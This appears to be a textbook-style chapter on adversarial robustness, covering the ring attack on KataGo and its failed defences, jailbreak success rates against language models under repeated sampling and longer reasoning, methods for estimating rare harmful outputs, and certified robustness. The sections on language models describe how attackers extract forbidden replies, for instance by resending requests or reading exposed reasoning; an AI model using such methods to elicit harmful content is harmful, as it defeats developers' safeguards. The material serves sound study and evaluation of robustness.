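In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Like any other player, an adversary can only place stones or pass, so every position it reaches is legal. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights or gradients. KataGo did not learn during the games.

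The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against an early version of KataGo without search. Each time the adversary won often enough, it faced a stronger version or one allowed more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but lost all 1,000 games after the researchers added a rule against premature passing. They then trained a second adversary against this modified version, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The table shows how the second adversary did against the original KataGo.

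| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Search helps, but no practical amount removes the weakness. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move when given 1 billion.

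Yet the adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. KataGo beats professionals, so amateurs could not beat the adversary if it were simply a stronger player than KataGo. It must be beating KataGo by exploiting a specific fault.

### Rings of stones

The adversary first builds a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that eventually form a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo had until move 189 to save its ring, with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found.

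David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that the network had learned a local method of judging whether a group is safe. A convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points, one layer at a time, so it could count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can travel round and include the same liberties more than once, which makes the group look safer than it is.

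Large rings of this kind are very rare in normal games. Wu roughly estimated that they matter in fewer than one game in a thousand. Self-play therefore does little to train the network in a better method, and a test on ordinary games would barely reveal the fault. To set up a ring, the adversary makes weak moves from the start and falls far behind, which an opponent playing normally has no reason to do. Rings are common in games against the adversary, however. The expert found that even in ten games the adversary lost, it had formed a ring or come within one stone of forming one. As with images, the frequency of errors depends on the reference distribution.

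Wang and colleagues also found something close to an adversarial image. In a position from a real game, changing the colour of one stone breaks the ring. This changes the score by at most one point and doesn't affect the best next move or which groups live or die, but many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently.

Most changes that fool image networks look like noise, but people can understand and use this Go attack. The Go expert learned the method from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server. He also won when that program started with nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have used rings to beat several other top programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The adversary itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF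 OpenGo. It had trained only against KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, even when playing other programs. The programs share the weakness, but each may need a somewhat different approach to exploit it.

### Three attempted defences

Robustness seems easy to achieve in Go. Programs are far better than people on average, and the rules limit what an attacker can do. Accuracy and robustness also do not conflict, because a program that avoids its worst mistakes plays better. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Go has no perturbation budget, so they judged robustness by whether a program makes losing mistakes that a person would not make, how much computation an attacker needs to train a winning adversary, and whether more search corrects the mistakes.

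KataGo's developers introduced one of the defences. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of self-play games from positions that contained rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary then won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% against a May 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against later versions, which had received more than twice as much training on ring positions.

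Another defence was to alternate between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had already faced.

The researchers also replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. If the fault came from passing information between neighbouring points, this change should have removed it. The new program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

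The table shows the results of newly trained adversaries. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the project by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
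| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position, and a group that had seemed lost survives. Training this adversary took only 6% as much computation as training KataGo. The last adversary of the nine-round series took 26% as much as the program it attacked, and the separately trained one took less than 5%.

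The defences made attacks harder, as the fall from 81% to 4% shows, but each one protected KataGo mainly against attacks it had already encountered. The new attacks used rings of different sizes with different stones inside them, and the programs had to learn to handle each variation separately, though people found them no harder. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as training the defence, which limited how many variations the nine rounds could cover.

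The transformer's failure shows that convolution is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes, because an opponent with the same weaknesses rarely sets up the positions that would reveal them. This fits Wu's point that rings are scarce, since either type of network would see few of them in training.

Changing the network may still help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by the researchers who discovered the ring attack, the attack's success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. This is a large improvement against known attacks, but all three defended programs above also did much better against known attacks than against new ones.

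Studies have found a similar gap in other games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic that performed about equally when they played each other. Their results differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them, although the study ran this test only once per agent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested methods that train an agent against a varied population of opponents, which some researchers had proposed as a remedy for self-play. These agents were generally harder to exploit than one trained alone, but every one eventually lost more than half its games to an opponent trained to beat it.

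### What an error means for a language model

For a language model, test accuracy corresponds to how often the model behaves well on ordinary requests. The error set corresponds to all the inputs that produce behaviour its developer trained it to avoid, such as helping with a crime.

The smallest possible edit to a text replaces, adds or removes a whole symbol, so text can't be changed as gradually as the brightness of a pixel. The number of edits is also a poor measure of similarity, since adding the word "not" can reverse a request, while rewriting every sentence can leave its meaning unchanged. An attacker who wants a forbidden answer from a language model usually doesn't care whether the input looks strange. The attack succeeds if the reply breaks the developer's rules, whereas an adversarial image has to keep its true label.

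Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can get an acceptable reply once and an unacceptable one the next time. Each input x therefore belongs to the error set to a degree, given by the probability q(x) that a reply to it is unacceptable. Ordinary testing estimates the average of q(x) over typical requests. An attacker looks for an input with a high q(x), or sends the same input repeatedly until a reply is unacceptable.

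If every attempt fails independently with the same probability q, the probability of at least one failure in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

A failure rate of 1% per attempt gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts. At 0.1% per attempt, reaching the same chance takes about 1,000 attempts. But the average rate does not fully determine the result of repeated attempts. Suppose that one harmful request in a hundred always gets an unacceptable reply and the others never do. The average is again 1%, but repeating each request 100 times still produces an unacceptable reply for only 1% of them. Evaluations therefore need to report results for repeated attempts as well as single ones. Very small failure rates are also hard to estimate from a limited sample.

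An attacker can use more computation to find a better input. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured the effect on classification tasks such as recognising spam, where a wrong answer is easy to define. As the attack used more computation, its success rate rose smoothly against both ordinary and adversarially trained models.

### Model size and reasoning time

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* also measured how much computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate against Pythia, a family of open language models in several sizes, as the defender used more computation for adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 at every model size tested, which gave attackers the advantage. If the slope were 0.5, a defender who used 100 times as much computation would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. But larger models shifted the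 curves in the defender's favour, and the paper suggests that defence could gain the advantage if this continues. This extrapolation assumes adversarial training, as do the gains from scale in robust image classifiers.

Many newer language models can use more computation on an answer by writing out intermediate reasoning first. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied this computation in two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training for the tasks they studied. More reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attack success rate fell towards zero. There were important exceptions, including settings where more reasoning did not help.

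Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when the attacker could read the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This is because each step is another chance to reveal something forbidden, even if the final answer is harmless. If that chance is 0.1% per step, the formula for repeated attempts gives about a 1% chance over ten steps and about 63% over 1,000. Hiding the reasoning does not fully solve the problem, because attackers may be able to extract it, and models that use external tools while reasoning can remain vulnerable.

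Reasoning may also help some models more than others. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning protects a model more when the parts of an attacked input resemble its training data. Some of the study's tests used altered images on models that accept both images and text. Extra reasoning added more robustness to models that were already robust, for instance through adversarial training. Less robust models benefited when the researchers reduced the attacker's budget, which kept the altered images closer to familiar ones. Further reasoning about instructions can help only if the model interprets the input well enough to apply them.

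Search in Go has a similar limit. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a correct move in eight of ten positions where it had made a losing move with 1,600. But the adversary trained against deeper search had learned to set traps that took longer to play out. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 for an earlier adversary trained against less search.

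### What carries over from images

In all three domains, good average performance is weak evidence of good worst-case performance, because the average depends on how often each kind of input occurs. As in image classification, searching for failures can find ones that sampling misses. For example, a fault that a trained adversary exploits in almost every game may not appear in millions of ordinary games.

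The geometric part of the account has no direct counterpart in Go or text. The half-space formula and the results for spheres depend on a distance and a known distribution of inputs. Counting the stones or words that differ between two inputs does not show how similar the inputs are in meaning. Go programs also make mistakes for a simpler reason. The game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and no feasible computation can play it perfectly, so some mistakes are certain, but they need not lie close to ordinary positions.

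A version of concentration of measure applies to strings of symbols. If the 1,000 symbols in a string are independent of each other and 1% of all such strings are errors, a standard inequality implies that at least 99% of strings can be turned into errors by changing at most 96 symbols. But in real text each word depends heavily on the others, and 96 unrestricted changes to a 1,000-word document could change its meaning entirely. The inequality therefore cannot explain why attacks on language models succeed, just as the theorems about evenly filled cubes do not explain why classifiers are fragile on photographs.

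## Why is the frequency hard to measure, and what can be bounded?

The simplest way to measure an error rate is to draw random inputs and count the mistakes. This works for common errors, but when errors are rare, the sample usually contains none, and many error rates are compatible with that result.

### What an error-free test shows

Suppose a classifier has an error rate p. The probability that n independent inputs contain no errors is (1 − p)^n. If that probability is below 5%, an error-free sample would be a surprise, so we can reject p with 95% confidence. The highest rate that we cannot reject satisfies

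(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3/n.

A network that got all 10,000 MNIST test digits right could still have an error rate of almost 3 in 10,000. Measuring a rate takes more samples than ruling it out, because the sample has to contain errors. In a sample of n inputs with error rate p, the number of errors typically differs from its expected value, np, by about √(np), so measuring the rate to within about 10% takes around 100 errors.

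| Error rate | Error-free samples that rule it out | Samples that measure it to within about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

One of the quadratic networks trained on the concentric spheres had an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰. Confirming by sampling that the rate is no higher would take almost ten million years at a million inputs per second. Gilmer and colleagues could estimate the rate only because they had formulas for both the network and the data.

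Without such a formula for photographs, researchers cannot generate new photographs at will or calculate how probable a particular one is. Most methods for estimating how often rare errors occur require one or the other, so researchers apply these methods to an artificial reference distribution, such as random noise around one image or random strings of words.

### Why a search can miss errors

Looking for the nearest error doesn't require a distribution, but an exact search can be extremely slow. *Reluplex* (2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Running the network quickly confirms whether a given input violates the property. But no known algorithm can always find such an input, or prove that none exists, in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns of on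 and off units. Computing the exact distance to the nearest error is at least as hard as checking whether an error exists within one budget, because anyone who knows the distance can do that check for every budget.

*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proved that verification remains hard in this sense even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. These are worst-case results, so a particular network may still be easy to verify.

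Attacks are faster because they search for errors without guaranteeing that they will find them. If a network first rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels, a tiny change usually leaves the rounded picture the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The attack fails even if errors are as close to the original picture as they were without rounding.

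A similar problem affected a published method for estimating a lower bound on the distance to the nearest error. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) note that the method's estimates were often larger than the distance to an error that an attack had already found. Goodfellow attributed this to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are a misleading guide to how close its errors are.

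Defences can also fail when the attacker changes. KataGo's defences worked mainly against adversaries it had already played, and repeating those attacks would not have revealed the remaining weakness. If an attack fails from 100 independent random starting points, the 3/n bound implies that it succeeds from less than about 3% of all possible starting points, but this bound doesn't apply to a different attack.

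A successful attack doesn't show how often a model fails either. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that an optimiser can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones if it searches the wrong kind of input.

### Which outputs count as errors

Webb and colleagues count a changed image as an error if the network classifies it differently from the original. At large budgets, the count includes images that no longer fit their original label. For instance, an L-infinity budget of 1 allows an image to be changed into any other input. Bartoldson and colleagues found images that no longer fit their label even at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

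Judging whether a language model's reply is harmful is also uncertain, and researchers often leave this to another model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, 10,000 times per model, and scored the replies with a trained judge model. When each model gave only its most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully and Olmo-3-7B answered 0.3%. With 10,000 random replies per request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests and Olmo to 17.9%.

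Such a result depends heavily on the judge's rare mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of completely safe requests would appear to produce a harmful reply. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B implies that the judge wrongly flagged fewer than about 1 in 50,000 of that model's replies on average, but it may make more mistakes on another model's replies.

### Reaching a rare error in stages

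Multilevel splitting, a method dating from 1951, replaces one very unlikely event with a chain of more likely ones. Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), researchers have also used it to estimate how often self-driving systems fail.

They give each input x a margin s(x), the highest raw score of any wrong class minus the raw score of the original class. An error has a margin of at least zero. If L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ are rising thresholds and the last is zero, then

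P(error) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ Lₖ₋₁).

The algorithm chooses the thresholds as it runs:

1. Draw N inputs from the reference distribution and compute their margins.
2. Set the threshold so that a tenth of the inputs reach it, or at zero if that is lower. Record the share that reaches it.
3. Discard the inputs below the threshold and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
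4. Move each copy many times by small random steps, and reject any step that takes it below the threshold or outside the allowed region. This spreads the copies out again.
5. Return to step 2 until the threshold is zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

For a probability of 10⁻⁹, this takes nine stages. With N = 10,000 and 1,000 moves per copy, it runs the network about 90 million times. If the inputs at each stage were independent, each share of one tenth would have a relative error of about 3%, and their product would have an error of about 9%. The real error can be larger because copies of the same survivor remain partly alike. Plain sampling needs around 100 billion runs to reach a 9% error.

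Webb and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two vehicles will collide. Exact verification had already shown which of 500 properties the network could violate. Splitting found violations of all 172 such properties and none of the other 328. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ inputs per property missed eight of the 172, so by the 3/n bound, each of the eight probably had a violation rate below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A typical splitting run took three seconds, compared with about three minutes for plain sampling.

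They also estimated how often uniform random changes within an L-infinity limit altered the answers of digit and photograph classifiers. The largest classifier was a CIFAR-100 network with about two million weights. Where errors were common enough to measure by plain sampling, the results closely matched their estimates. The estimated error rate fell smoothly as the limit shrank. Their method needed more moves per stage for CIFAR-10 images than for digits to reach the same accuracy.

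If a network has no errors in the region, the thresholds can rise forever without reaching zero. The algorithm therefore stops and returns zero when its running estimate falls below a chosen cut-off, which in one experiment was e^(−250), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Webb and colleagues used the algorithm to follow a digit-classifying network through training meant to protect it from changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Errors under changes of up to 0.2 became rarer, but errors under changes of up to 0.3 started becoming more common again after about 20 passes through the training data.

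An attack can still succeed when the probability of error is below even this low cut-off. In the earlier example, weak noise crosses a nearby flat boundary with probability 10⁻¹⁴³, so splitting would return zero, although an attacker could cross that boundary easily. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be unsuitable against an effective adversary, because the errors may have probability below the cut-off or exactly zero.

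### Rare outputs of language models

Estimating how often rare errors occur is harder for text than for images, because text can't be changed in small random steps as images can. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple case in which small language models received random strings of tokens (words or word fragments). They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction for what comes next. The tokens in each string were independent, so the probability of any string was known.

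"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on eight kinds of random string. For each kind, it ran the model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) samples to find the reference probabilities, then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. It allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

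Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model fails only if three particular tokens appear in three given positions, each with probability 1/1,000, so the failure rate is 10⁻⁹. If we instead sample each token with probability 1/2, one string in eight causes a failure. We weight each failure by its original probability divided by its new one, (0.001/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹. The average over all strings is then 8 × 10⁻⁹ / 8 = 10⁻⁹, the correct rate.

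Importance sampling depends on a successful search for failures, because the correction cannot account for failures that the new distribution almost never produces. If the search misses a second, equally likely set of three tokens that also causes the failure, the estimate will normally be half the true rate.

Wu and Hilton also tried to avoid that search by modelling the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute. Their best method of this type, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the final activations from each of n random inputs into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make n² artificial activations, about 4.3 billion for 65,536 inputs, and counts how many would produce the target token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

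Importance sampling did better than the activation methods, and quadratic logit decomposition did better than fitting a Gaussian curve to the score difference. This ranking might not hold for every network. Wu and Hilton give the example of a program that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string that looks random. No feasible search can find an input that produces a chosen hash, so importance sampling would estimate the probability as zero. Treating the output as random instead gives a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

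The ranking of methods also depends on the loss used to score errors. Wu and Hilton's loss is 6.7 for an estimate that is ten times too low and 1.4 for one that is ten times too high. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with several losses and added a version of multilevel splitting that moves through activations instead of text. When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting generally did best. When it penalized underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

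Splitting in activation space may reach some activations that no possible text could produce. The reference probabilities are also uncertain. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, the 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits, which gives a standard error of about 48% of the estimate. All these tests used models with one to four layers, far smaller than those in common use.

For some networks, mathematical estimates can replace sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives such estimates for wide, fully connected networks with random weights. Extending the method to trained language models would require a way to describe the structure that training adds.

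Other recent work keeps the request fixed and estimates how often the model's random word choices lead to a bad reply. Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, made by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, and then weight the replies to estimate the original model's rate. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original model directly, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 10⁻⁴. But they need examples of unsafe replies to build the unsafe version.

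Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid that requirement by adjusting the model's weights to make the event more likely, guided by a smooth score that stands in for the event. On GPT-2 Small, after this training, estimates from 128 samples came within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeated runs, on average over events rarer than 10⁻⁷. In the tests that were easiest to check, with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training is counted. These events were much easier to define than harm, and the largest model tested had about 2.6 billion weights.

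### From a small test to a large deployment

At a failure rate of one in a million, a test of 10,000 trials has a 99% chance of finding no failures. If users send a million requests a day, an example Angell and colleagues also use, the expected number of failures is one a day, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. At a billion requests a day, the expected number is about 1,000.

Jones and colleagues try to predict rare failures from a test in which none occur. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a random reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They can do this without observing a failure, for instance by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful sentence. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method forecasts how the highest probabilities rise as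 the number of queries grows.

It first converts each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in random samples, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then for large n

ln(1/n) = aQ(n) + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and use the line to predict Q(n) for a larger n. Under this formula, the logarithm of the corresponding probability shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

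Suppose the worst query in 100 has a failure probability of 1 in 1,000,000, and the worst in 1,000 has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has gone from −6 to −4, shrinking in magnitude by a third. Assuming it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries gives the following forecast.

| Queries | Failure probability of the worst query |
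|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 15 |

A small error in the test changes such a forecast considerably. If the worst query in 1,000 had a failure probability of 1 in 30,000 instead, the forecast for a million queries would be 1 in 72.

Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the observed value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Some forecasts missed by much more, so the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error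 of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply among up to 500,000 queries, drawn with repeats from a smaller set. They found that this chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a harmful reply. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten.

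The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who learns from failed attempts breaks that assumption, and ordinary users who find new uses for a model may break it too. For most forecasts, the tests covered at most about 1,000 times the original number of queries, so a prediction for billions of queries would rely on the pattern continuing far beyond the tested range.

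### A guaranteed distance from random noise

Some methods prove that no error lies within a certain distance of an input, instead of estimating how rare errors are. Randomised smoothing does this by replacing the classifier with one that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times and returns the class that the original network chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

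Suppose the network assigns noisy copies of an image to class A with probability at least p_A, and to any other class with probability at most p_B. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every change with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The formula follows from a worst case. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies shifts by the same distance. Of all regions that contain a share p_A of the original cloud, the one that loses the most is a half-space that the cloud moves directly away from. Class A therefore keeps a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and by the same argument another class can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The two bounds are equal at r = R. If p_B is 1 − p_A, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is also the distance to a flat boundary in the half-space formula.

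With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. In practice, p_A has to be estimated from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and each certificate takes thousands of runs of the network. If the network assigns all of 10,000 noisy copies to class A, the 3/n bound gives p_A ≥ 0.9997 with 95% confidence, and a radius of about 1.72. Ten times as many copies, all assigned to A, would raise the radius only to about 2.01. Stronger noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the picture harder for the network to recognise.

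In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49% of ImageNet photographs against changes with an L2 length below 0.5. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later methods that certify against larger changes, for instance by adding adversarial training. In a photograph with 150,528 values, a change of length 0.5 averages about a third of a step per value on the 256-step scale. The usual L-infinity budget of 4/255 allows an L2 length of up to 6.1, so a certificate with radius 0.5 does not cover most changes within that budget.

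The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, and it guarantees that the answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses certified wrong answers to measure the strength of attacks on smoothed networks. It looks for an adversarial image with a large certified radius, within which every image gets the same wrong answer.

### Checking every case

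Exact verification can prove a property of the original network, with no sampling error. Reluplex starts from linear equations for the network's layers and the allowed inputs, and looks for values that satisfy them but violate the desired property. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes how it lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule, then tries to repair them one at a time. If repairs fail, it splits the problem into two cases, one with a unit on and one with it off. According to *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), each step of the search finds a counterexample, shows that the current case has none and backtracks, or fixes another unit as on or off.

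Allowing only small changes to the input reduces the number of cases to check. If a unit's input stays between 0.2 and 0.9 for every allowed change, the unit is always on, and the case where it is off can be ignored. If only 20 of 300 units can switch, at most 2²⁰, or about a million, on/off patterns remain. Researchers used Reluplex to prove several properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, designed to give collision-avoidance advice on board aircraft, including that small changes to certain inputs did not alter the advice. Large image networks have far more units, so they can leave many more patterns to check.

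Faster methods calculate a region that contains every output the network could produce within the budget. If the whole region belongs to the correct class, the image is safe. Otherwise the result is undecided, because the network may never produce the outputs that fall outside that class. For example, such a method might certify 60% of test images while an attack breaks 30%, including images the network already gets wrong. Robust accuracy on the test set is then between 60% and 70%. Webb and colleagues found that one method of this type ran out of memory on a small digit-recognition network at budgets of 0.2 and 0.3, because too many units could switch.

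All of these certificates depend on the chosen set of changes. A proof for an L2 or L-infinity budget does not cover a rotated picture, or one taken in fog, if the change exceeds the budget. Each proof also applies to only one image or one specified region. The certified accuracy on a test set is therefore an estimate of what fraction of future images will receive a certificate, and it holds only if those images come from the same distribution as the test set.
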